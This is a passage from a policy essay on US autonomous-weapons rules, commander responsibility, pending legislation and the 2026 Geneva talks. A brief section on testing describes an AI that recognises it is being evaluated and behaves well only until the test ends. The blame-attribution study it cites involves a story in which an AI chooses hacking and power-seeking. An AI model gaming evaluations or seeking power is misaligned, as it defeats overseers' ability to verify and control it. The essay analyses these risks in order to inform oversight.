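Suppose a drone searches for missile launchers at 100 kilometres an hour and can see a strip one kilometre wide. In 30 minutes it covers 50 square kilometres. If there is one truck that resembles a launcher in every five square kilometres, and the software mistakes one such truck in a hundred for the real thing, then a drone that finds no launcher has this chance of attacking a truck:

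1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

With a limit of six minutes, the weapon would pass only two such trucks, and the chance would drop to about 2%. This calculation again assumes that the errors are independent. If every truck were the same model, the software might misidentify all of them. The weapon would also search only a fifth of the ground, which would make it less useful militarily. The directive sets no figures for time or area and leaves them to the people who design and use each weapon.

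The directive also requires engineers to verify that a system meets its specification, validate that it suits its purpose, and test it in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody expected and that arises when parts interact. This would include behaviour that involves no machine agency, such as Patriot's ghost tracks. Testers can't write a test for a specific behaviour they haven't foreseen, so the best they can do is vary conditions widely and look for surprises.

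After the first operational tests, the armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. Before fielding, senior officials must confirm that someone is monitoring for changes in data inputs and use, so the directive in effect has a rule about distribution shift. Developers must also show that they can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

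The directive requires rigorous robustness testing for AI in weapons, although it leaves the detailed methods to other guidance. It does not cover AI outside weapons. NOTUS therefore went too far in reporting in June that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and an interface that shows the system's status. The interface should show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. If Patriot had met that standard in 2003, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready might have realised that one would fire. An off switch may be less useful for a weapon that works out of radio contact. The directive does not require an operator to supervise every autonomous weapon, so for some of them the built-in limits on time and area may be the only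 way to end an attack.

Finally, some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

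For weapons that use AI, the directive adds the department's five AI Ethical Principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for AI. "Equitable" commits the department to minimising unintended bias. "Traceable" requires staff to have a suitable understanding of the technology, with methods and data that others can audit. "Reliable" means that each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses and that the department tests it within those uses. This requirement suits a program that recognises tanks better than a language model that people can ask to do almost anything.

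The fifth principle, "governable", comes closest to requiring something like judgment from a machine. It commits the department to engineering AI that fulfils its function "while possessing the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". Taken literally, this means the AI itself must have that ability. A system could have it in a limited way, such as by refusing to fire outside a boundary. To have it in general, the system would need some grasp of what its users wanted, which it lacks according to both the tool view and the rival inference.

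### One drone in the review process

A small attack drone might search a set area for mobile missile launchers and dive on the first one it recognises without an operator approving the strike, even if the enemy is jamming its radio.

The directive applies because the drone is a guided weapon, not an excluded system such as a mine or a cyber tool. The drone is autonomous because its operators have named a type of target rather than particular launchers. If it needed an operator's approval for each target, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. But a weapon intended to work both ways still needs the review, so the manufacturer could not avoid it by adding an approval button and keeping the independent mode.

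The drone is new, so no earlier approval covers it. It also meets none of the three remaining exemptions for autonomous weapons. These cover operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and devices that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

So the drone goes to the three officials before formal development. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the drone will stay within its limits, and that its method of choosing targets accounts for risks to other objects, such as the trucks in the calculation above. They also need a preliminary legal review and plans for realistic tests. If they refuse approval, the department may not develop the drone.

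Before the drone is fielded, reviewers check that its developers have shown in tests how it performs against possible enemy countermeasures and that they can correct it quickly. Operators must be trained on its capabilities and limitations, and lawyers must have completed their review.

If engineers substantially change the approved drone's algorithms, or the military wants to move it from open desert to a city, the drone may need both reviews again. Authority over an operation does not allow commanders to use the drone outside its approval.

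The outcome doesn't depend at any stage on whether the drone understands what a launcher is. If its makers replaced its neural network with a simple program that matched outlines, the drone would go through the same stages, though the AI principles might no longer apply and the test results could be quite different.

### Lighter rules for some weapons

Directive 3000.09 exempts some weapons from senior review because of how they are used and controlled, not because they have low agency. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because an operator selects the target. Supervised defensive weapons are exempt because they protect one place or vehicle against attacks that leave little time to respond, they engage equipment and not people, and someone can stop them.

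The exemption for defensive weapons seems to cover Patriot and Aegis, which have the best-documented accidents of any such weapons. That reading requires a crewed aircraft to count as "materiel", a term the directive leaves to a separate dictionary. But the exemption removes only the senior review. The rules on testing, training and interfaces still apply, and they address most of what went wrong in the 2003 Patriot accidents. The three officials who conduct the senior review might not have noticed that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad.

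The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the general requirements for testing and human judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may have a wider power, because it can waive any requirement not in statute, which on its face could include much of the directive.

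The definition of failure makes the same kind of allowance. Minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets." This is reasonable, because a defensive gun that never fired, to avoid hitting friendly aircraft, would also fail to stop missiles. But the directive does not define an acceptable level, so two officials could apply it in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same weapon.

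### What falls outside

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. Other laws and policies may still govern them.

The directive excludes both mines and cyber agents, which shows how little its boundary has to do with agency. A mine goes off when something triggers it, and has about as little agency as a weapon can have. A cyber agent might probe a network, change its plan when a defence blocks it, and try another way in.

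The last exclusion matters most for AI. Software that ranks targets for a person to approve is probably not a weapon system under the directive, though CSIS thinks it should be. The directive's requirements on testing, interfaces and records therefore did not clearly apply to Maven when, according to Bloomberg, it recommended the school in Minab as a target. Just Security finds it similarly unclear where language-model agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit, and suggests that autonomy may no longer be mainly in the weapon. If so, a policy that begins when a weapon is activated will miss many important decisions.

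### Is a human always in the loop?

A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human "in the loop". The word "loop" doesn't appear in it, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that engages targets with no further human intervention. The directive provides for three kinds of weapon, which the Congressional Research Service describes in the usual terminology: semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop", supervised autonomous weapons have a human "on the loop" who can halt them, and other autonomous weapons have the human "out of the loop".

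The official may have been using "human in the loop" more loosely, to mean that a person always decides to activate the weapon and sets its limits. The claim would then fit the directive much better, but it would be a far weaker assurance of human control. The attack drone would still count as having a human in the loop when it mistakenly selected a truck as its target while its radio was jammed.

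The statement could also have been about practice, since the department might never have used the permission the directive gives. That can't be literally true of older defensive weapons, given the accidental Patriot launch that destroyed the F/A-18. Outsiders can't check whether it is true of newer and offensive weapons. Just Security reads the policy as not currently authorising offensive, fully autonomous weapons and knows of no reports of their deployment, but notes that the department has not directly denied deploying them. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through its review.

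### The order to revise it

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gives Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year afterwards because the abilities of AI systems are changing so quickly. It also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's main policy on AI in national security. The Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

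The memorandum criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" but does not specify which of the directive's safeguards should go. The White House also wants AI systems to be reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing without failure under given conditions, and its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the conditions the makers intended. An agency that took this definition of robustness seriously would have to do more testing.

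The memorandum, whose main purpose is to speed up adoption, defines a steerable system as one that people can get to "pursue a given set of objectives", which is agency in the thin sense. It thus describes AI in more agent-like terms than the directive it orders to be revised. It also contains no argument that AI is safe because it has no will.

A week later, Senator Gallego sent Hegseth a letter with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. The questions cover friendly fire, civilians in countries that host American forces, how often the department briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's unit for such weapons, has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Gallego also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allied soldiers, so that the host country would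 expel American forces or close its airspace to them. The enemy would only need to know how the weapon reacts, and ordinary accident statistics wouldn't reveal the danger. Hegseth had not replied when NOTUS interviewed Gallego the following week.

Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision for the Biden administration, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the armed forces would put reliability first in the weapons they deploy, and that the existing text could adapt to new technology. But he also thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

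### The Senate's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to do that in its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets military policy. It finished the draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment and adds firmer conditions. Systems would have to permit supervision, give the people in charge adequate monitoring data, include ways to intervene or end an operation, and have a fail-safe that restores manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like. The objection holds even with these conditions, because they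 describe equipment and information, and an officer with a perfect monitoring screen could still approve strikes by habit.

The bill would write the existing review process into law and make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association reports that a budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Kelly of Arizona that the committee adopted in part, would have the office publish its standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, unclassified as far as practicable. Outsiders could then judge the standards even if the test results stayed secret.

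The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would include the near misses that accident records usually leave out, but calculating failure rates would still require knowing how often the systems were used.

Much of the committee's text follows a bill that Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) two days earlier. Their bill rewrites the principle of governable AI so that human operators, not the AI, must "retain the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences or behaviors", along with a means of shutting the system down. This removes the ambiguity in the original principle and makes people responsible for noticing problems, as the rival inference would. The bill also covers AI capabilities that support weapons, and would require the department to categorise them by how much human judgment is needed to reduce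 risks to its own personnel and civilians. That rule could cover software like Maven, which the directive seems to leave out.

The Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Kelly's contribution as codifying the 2023 policy. This would matter even if the wording hardly changed, because Hegseth can rewrite a directive and a deputy can waive its senior review, but neither can repeal an act of Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would also forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but not from helping to choose nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed prohibiting both.

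### Where both stand

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No reissued directive appears in the public record up to early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, but that notice need not be public.

The bill faces opposition that has little to do with AI. Senate Democrats blocked it on 14 July over the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reports. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House passed its own version eight days later by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that ties it to a disputed bill on voter identification. In the autumn, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary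 of the separate funding bill, still cited the policy bill by its Senate number, S. 4784, so it had apparently not become law by then. If Congress does not pass the policy bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Pentagon has meanwhile moved ahead with the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would use these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials set the deadlines exactly two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

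## If commanders are responsible, does it follow that they are in control?

The fourth premise of the tool view is that a commander who uses an AI system fully controls it. Officials seldom argue for this outright. They stress that a person decides on every strike and answers for it, which makes control seem settled. Hegseth assured senators that the military obeys the law and that "humans make decisions", according to CNN. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026) quotes a post from 11 March 2026 in which Admiral Cooper wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Both men were describing formal authority, which a person can have without effective control.

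### Duties fall on people

The tool view is right about the law. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, the main American guide to the rules of armed conflict, says that even when weapons select their own targets, the law binds persons, not weapons. Persons have the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians and the duty of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The weapon's software therefore does not have to work out what is lawful. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a paper for United Nations talks, gives homing missiles as a precedent. Armed forces have used them for many years, and nobody has ever required the missile itself to determine that an attack is legal.

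An AI system can't carry the blame. An officer may cite its recommendation as evidence of having acted reasonably, but that doesn't make the software the offender. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, describes the American position as keeping responsibility with commanders, operators, and the people who design or approve a system. That position is worth defending because, if a machine could be guilty, everyone involved in a bad strike could blame it, and no court could punish it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned against seeing machines as agents (CNAS, 2015) for the related reason that people, not machines, obey or break the laws of war.

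None of this supports lighter rules, and some of it supports stricter ones. The manual starts from the premise that a weapon is only a tool, and concludes that a person using one with more sophisticated autonomous functions may have to take more precautions, such as monitoring it or building in a timer that switches it off. CNAS (2016) went further, arguing that because weapons are tools and not combatants, people need enough information and time to judge whether an attack is lawful, and must be able to tell when the tool is no longer suitable.

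CNN's legal experts noted that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but otherwise sets no explicit limits on where AI may enter the kill chain. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced in July 2023 that a third update had expanded the guidance on deciding whether a person or object is a lawful target. Under the manual, commanders are now to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. An officer can follow that rule in good faith and still attack a school, as apparently happened at Minab, if the available information is ten years old.

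### Answering for what one can't control

On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. Its captain, Commander Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin. The Navy relieved him of command, although nobody thought he had been steering. Navies hold captains responsible for what happens while they sleep because this gives captains a strong reason to train the crew well and leave good standing orders. Under a similar US Army rule, commanders are responsible for everything their unit does or fails to do. The rule would lose most of its purpose if it covered only what a commander could control at the time.

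Holding commanders legally responsible for AI doesn't show that they control it. A defender of the tool view might argue that it does, because the law is just and it would be unjust to hold people responsible for things they can't control. But this uses the fairness of a rule as evidence about how equipment behaves. If tests showed that commanders could not predict or stop a weapon, the reasonable conclusion would be that the rule was unfair to them or that they should not have the weapon.

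The Australian army site The Cove gives an example of a commander who has responsibility but little control. The commander may have to answer for target recommendations from an AI system that they neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit, and they have at most ninety seconds to decide. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles for such cases but doesn't yet define an operational standard, so it is unclear what a commander must do to meet that responsibility.

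### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have asked whether anyone can be responsible once control is gone, rather than inferring control from responsibility.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose a different course. The maker of an ordinary machine knows how it will behave, and an operator who follows the manual can pass the blame for a defect back to the maker. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory acts on rules that neither of them wrote or can predict, so neither meets the conditions. The machine can't be responsible either. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is to blame, and he thought giving them up was unrealistic.

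Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and looked for someone to hold responsible. The programmers may have warned that the system could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system is meant to make its own choices. The commander didn't order the attack. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow believes that in a just war it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death, and concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong. He compares it to using child soldiers, who act for themselves but can't fully answer for what they do.

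The two arguments depend on machine agency to different degrees. Sparrow's aircraft has its own reasons for bombing the soldiers, which is why blaming its commander seems unfair. Under premise 1 of the tool view, no present system has reasons of its own, so a supporter of that view can dismiss Sparrow's case as fiction. Matthias's argument is harder to dismiss because it applies to any machine that its users can't predict. That can include an image-recognition program with no goals, especially if engineers keep retraining it in the field.

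The usual reply is that responsibility attaches to the decision to deploy. Sparrow considered this himself. An artillery officer knows that some shells will land in the wrong place, and accepts responsibility for that risk by firing. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong object once in every 100 uses, and a commander plans to use it 300 times. The chance of at least one such attack is

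1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The commander can foresee that an attack will almost certainly go wrong, though not which one, and can decide against using the weapon. Sparrow accepted this reasoning for weapons that are merely unreliable, but thought it did not apply to a weapon that really chooses.

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard uses that concession to deny that there is any gap. He argues that the machine is responsible if it is a genuine agent, and that otherwise its behaviour traces back to the people who built and deployed it. This seems too quick, because behaviour can trace back to a hundred people even if none of them did anything wrong, as when engineers, testers and planners each make a sensible choice and the choices combine badly.

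Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that some deaths may be nobody's fault. Regulators allow a certain rate of failure in most engineered products. They argue that if a weapon fails more often than its permitted rate, somebody is at fault, perhaps its maker, its user or the regulator. If it fails no more often than that, nobody is at fault, which is acceptable provided the limit was fair to the people at risk.

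That is the most convincing of these replies, but it doesn't help the tool view much, because it replaces the claim that commanders control the outcome with a known failure rate and a fair limit. Without a measured rate, the commander in the calculation has no 1% figure to accept and would be gambling with other people's lives at unknown odds. The deployment reply therefore works only where somebody has tested the system, and Kuntz found that the Pentagon lacks a systematic way to predict such errors. Anyone who wants to hold commanders fairly responsible for AI has a reason to support rules on testing and disclosure.

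### Command responsibility

In ordinary military speech, command responsibility just means that commanders answer for their units. In criminal law the term is much narrower. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty of subordinates' crimes if four things are true:

- The forces were under the commander's effective command and control, or effective authority and control.
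- They committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly.
- The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it, stop it or report it to the authorities.

The United States hasn't joined the court, but it recognises a similar rule.

The first condition is awkward for the tool view, because it requires a prosecutor to prove control. A UN tribunal applied this principle in the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia where guards murdered and tortured detainees in 1992. In 1998 it convicted Zdravko Mucić, who in practice ran the camp, although his formal appointment was disputed. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who held a senior military post in the region, because the prosecution had not shown that he had command over the camp and its guards. The judges asked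 whether each man was actually able to prevent or punish the crimes, and did not treat an official title as decisive.

The rule fits machines badly in other ways. Software can't have the guilty state of mind that a war crime requires, so there is no subordinate's offence for the commander to answer for, and nobody can report software to a prosecutor. A commander normally learns that soldiers are about to commit a crime from signs that other people can recognize, such as threats, drinking or earlier abuse. A targeting program may give no such warning and work perfectly until it processes an unfamiliar scene.

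A commander who sends a weapon in order to kill civilians is directly guilty, and no special rule is needed to convict them. A commander who uses a poorly understood system and kills civilians by mistake is harder to convict. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so this commander can't be convicted of them directly, and can't be convicted for a subordinate's crime because no subordinate committed one. Many mistaken strikes without AI also end with no one convicted, so the gap isn't new. But AI could widen it by adding more decisions for which no one is criminally responsible.

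Other remedies remain. American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, so an officer who ignored a test report could face a court-martial. A legislature could also adapt Article 28 to weapons, making commanders liable if they knew or should have known that a system was misbehaving and did nothing. The legislature would have to define what a commander should know about software, which again means specifying tests and warnings. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes making states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons without proof of fault. That would compensate victims and give governments a reason to buy safer weapons, but it would not make commanders better able to control them.

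### Mission command

Mission command is the US Army's theory of how much freedom to give someone who will act out of sight of headquarters. Army Doctrine Publication 6-0, *Mission Command* (2019), sets it out. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide much of how to do it. The "why" is part of the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. If the plan fails, subordinates are supposed to keep working towards that purpose without waiting for new orders, even if that means departing from the old ones.

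The Army doesn't hand out this freedom unconditionally. It expects competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation, and commanders keep tighter control over new or poorly trained teams. This supplies a military version of the rival inference:

1. Subordinates get discretion because, among other things, they understand what their commander is trying to achieve.
2. An AI system doesn't understand this, however skilled it is.
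3. So commanders should give it less discretion than they would give an equally skilled subordinate.

The word "skilled" matters here, since a machine can be better than a lieutenant at the task and worse at noticing that the task no longer makes sense. Suppose that a program makes the right choice in 99% of situations its designers planned for and 50% of the others, while a lieutenant manages 95% and 85%. If a fraction u of situations are unplanned, the program does better overall when

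0.99(1 − u) + 0.5u > 0.95(1 − u) + 0.85u,

which means when u is below about 10%. The figures are invented, but they show what kind of limit the argument supports. It favours keeping the program where surprises are rare, and gives little reason to restrict how it works there. It also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If the mistakes in unplanned situations are the ones that kill refugees on a bridge, the threshold should be lower.

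Defenders of the tool view can answer the whole argument well by saying that nobody ever gave a weapon discretion. Artillery crews follow rules about danger zones, ammunition and maintenance, and don't base their trust in a howitzer on whether it understands the colonel's intent. The Department of Defense treats autonomous weapons similarly in its summary of Directive 3000.09, under which people who authorise, direct or operate them must follow the law of war, the rules of engagement and "weapon system safety rules". The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) mentions commander's intent only in the directive's definition of an unintended engagement, where people measure the damage against it and the weapon doesn't have to share it. On this view, comparing a drone with a lieutenant repeats the mistake of treating machines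 as people. States in the UN talks adopted a guiding principle against that mistake in 2019.

This reply is right about the category, but it doesn't follow that the rules should be looser. Safety rules get stricter as equipment becomes more dangerous or less predictable. A range officer who doesn't know where a new rocket will land clears a bigger area. The same reasoning supports limits on where and for how long a drone that may misidentify trucks can operate, much as the mission-command argument does. The two sides may therefore write similar rules even if they disagree about whether "discretion" is the right word.

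The comparison with subordinates also becomes harder to avoid when software takes over subordinates' work. Unlike a howitzer, a program that decides which of 500 reports deserves attention does part of an intelligence officer's job. Officers had discretion over that work because they understood what mattered to the commander. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* accepts that software can have latitude and proposes to vary it by function. Systems that gather and classify intelligence would get more, while any step that designates or engages a target would need immediate human evaluation and approval.

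Minab illustrates a risk of that division. A person had to approve the strike, but the error was in an intelligence record. Looser rules for the early steps can determine what the person at the last step sees.

### Software that starts a step

Doctrine is official guidance on how armed forces should operate. It isn't law, and officers apply it with judgment, but it shapes training and how staffs divide their work. The US Air Force's *Recently Published Doctrine* lists Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 8 April 2025. A more consequential change is to joint targeting, the process all the services use to choose targets and match weapons to them.

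Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April but hadn't published it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises the report for La Nouvelle Tribune, a news site in Benin. Existing procedures assume that a human operator initiates each action, whereas the revision envisages systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the work had taken several years and drew on lessons from various operations. A defence official said that the department's AI tools don't select and strike targets autonomously.

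The official's statement is compatible with the revision, since software could start a search, reassign a drone or open a file on a possible target without attacking anything. A simple version already exists. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that combines data from satellites, radars, ship-tracking signals and social media. Palantir says the platform can alert operators automatically when conditions they have set are met. In a sense, a person still initiates the alert by writing the condition in advance, though that would change if the software also chose the conditions.

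"Under human supervision" can also describe two very different jobs. Suppose software has 100 steps to carry out each hour and an officer has time to examine 40. If each step needs the officer's approval, 60 are still waiting at the end of the hour. If each goes ahead unless the officer objects, 60 have gone ahead without anyone examining them. The officer has the same authority in both cases but far less control in the second. Amoussou's account of the doctrine doesn't make clear which arrangement applies, and the answer may differ between steps.

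The Washington Times (2024) reported that Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said someone would always be accountable for military AI. But he did not think it was still possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. A colonel at the same event described a move from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions. Martell's two remarks are consistent only if someone can be accountable for a system without controlling it from moment to moment, which he evidently believed.

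### Whom do people blame?

Commanders may remain legally responsible while the public places responsibility elsewhere. This matters because courts and inquiries rely partly on common-sense ideas about what caused an event. Carro and Lagnado tested those ideas in experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026).

British and American participants read a story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each on scales from 0 to 100. In the first study, with 50 participants, the user merely told the AI to make money and it chose hacking as the way to do so. Participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80 against 42) and as more blameworthy (78 against 45). The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. These are the average ratings:

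| Who decided what | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Letting the AI choose the means made a big difference. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant further difference, even though in that version it had decided to seek power over society. In mission command, a commander also sets the goal and leaves the means to subordinates. If these results carry over to war, a commander who delegates to software in this way might escape much of the public blame while remaining fully answerable in law.

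These results may not carry over well to military commanders. The story is civilian, and the user in the top row ordered a crime while the user in the middle row made an innocent request. That difference must explain some of the fall in blame, so the AI's greater freedom can't explain all of it. The innocent request is the closer parallel to a commander who orders a lawful attack and gets an unlawful result, though a trained officer using a weapon has duties that someone asking a chatbot for money doesn't.

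In a further study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Participants judged the human to be the greater cause, even when the human was only carrying out what the AI had specified. People seem to hold a human who follows orders more responsible than a machine that does. That is good news for anyone who fears that soldiers will use a computer's recommendation to avoid blame. Another version added the system's developer. Participants saw the developer as a strong cause and the user as less of one, but they didn't lower their rating of the AI. People might shift some of a commander's blame to a military contractor in the same way.

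The ratings measure participants' opinions about a story whose facts they already knew. An investigator has to find out what a commander could foresee and prevent, and asking people who they think was to blame won't reveal that.

### The Geneva agreement

When the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, they mainly disagreed about whether the existing law of war is enough for autonomous weapons. The convention restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and its 128 parties decide by consensus. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued that existing law already governs these technologies, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments held that the laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign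 coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argued in March that some of the law's categories fit general target profiles poorly. An ordinary building becomes a lawful target only because of how an enemy uses or intends to use it, and recognising this depends on subtle cues. A person's status can change just before a strike, as when a soldier surrenders. Giving the commander the whole duty doesn't help if the weapon acts after the commander's information is out of date.

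The ICRC also pointed to mines as a precedent. A mine has no intentions and can't tell a soldier from a child, and a person is always responsible for laying it. But because mines can harm people after the soldiers who laid them have left, states added restrictions and precautions, and many later banned anti-personnel mines.

On 21 November the conference reached a compromise under which a group of governmental experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Thöni expects the experts to identify which weapons the law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, which the states will not decide until it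 has been drafted. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate for a binding treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome watered down.

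## When does low agency support lighter rules?

Some safeguards protect only against a machine working towards something its users don't want, which a machine can do only if it has goals. If a system has no goals, the armed forces can drop those safeguards. They would still need the ones that guard against mistakes, which any machine can make. Someone can make this argument for lighter rules without claiming that commanders fully control AI.

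Low agency supports the claim that a system without goals of its own needs fewer safeguards than an equally capable one that has them. The tool view assumes that such a system needs few safeguards overall. That doesn't follow, because guarding against mistakes may take a lot of work by itself. Dams have no goals, but engineers still inspect them regularly because a failure would endanger the people who live below them.

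### Why a clean test is better evidence

The case for giving low-agency systems lighter rules than other systems is most convincing for testing. A system that pursues aims and can recognise a test may have a reason to behave well until the test is over. A missile's seeker has no such reason, so if it ignores a decoy on the test range, it should ignore the same decoy under the same conditions in war.

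Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why more tests don't fix the problem for a system that acts strategically. If a model detects that it is being tested and follows one policy throughout, a thousand clean results are evidence only about that policy. With a seeker, each trial under new conditions adds evidence.

A machine without goals can still mislead testers if people set it up to do so. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may already have adjusted a system to pass. Volkswagen went further and deliberately sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. University researchers helped expose the scheme by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Weapons need similar independent tests in realistic conditions.

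The comparative claim also holds only if "goals of its own" means goals that might conflict with the commander's. A subordinate who shares the commander's purpose can achieve that purpose despite a bad order, which a machine without goals can't do. But a commander would first have to know that a machine shared the purpose, and a test that finds no problems is weak evidence of that.

### Forty years of guns and missiles

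Supporters of lighter rules can also point to long experience. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Navy has deployed the Phalanx Close-In Weapon System since 1980 and has used it safely for decades, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

Horowitz also told Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Pilots have long fired radar-homing missiles that nobody supervises after launch, even though the radar might be on the roof of a school. Horowitz thinks these weapons are far better than the area bombing they replaced.

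The Phalanx gun has a good but imperfect record. In February 1991 an American frigate's Phalanx fired at decoy material released by the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In June 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Such accidents seem rare given how many navies have carried the gun and for how long.

This experience is weaker evidence about newer weapons. Horowitz describes most of the older ones as essentially deterministic, meaning that they follow fixed rules. A neural network trained on pictures of tanks has no such rules for an engineer to read, even if it always gives the same answer to the same picture. The Phalanx's record therefore supports light supervision of similar guns facing similar targets, but provides little evidence about how closely to supervise an image classifier used over a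 city.

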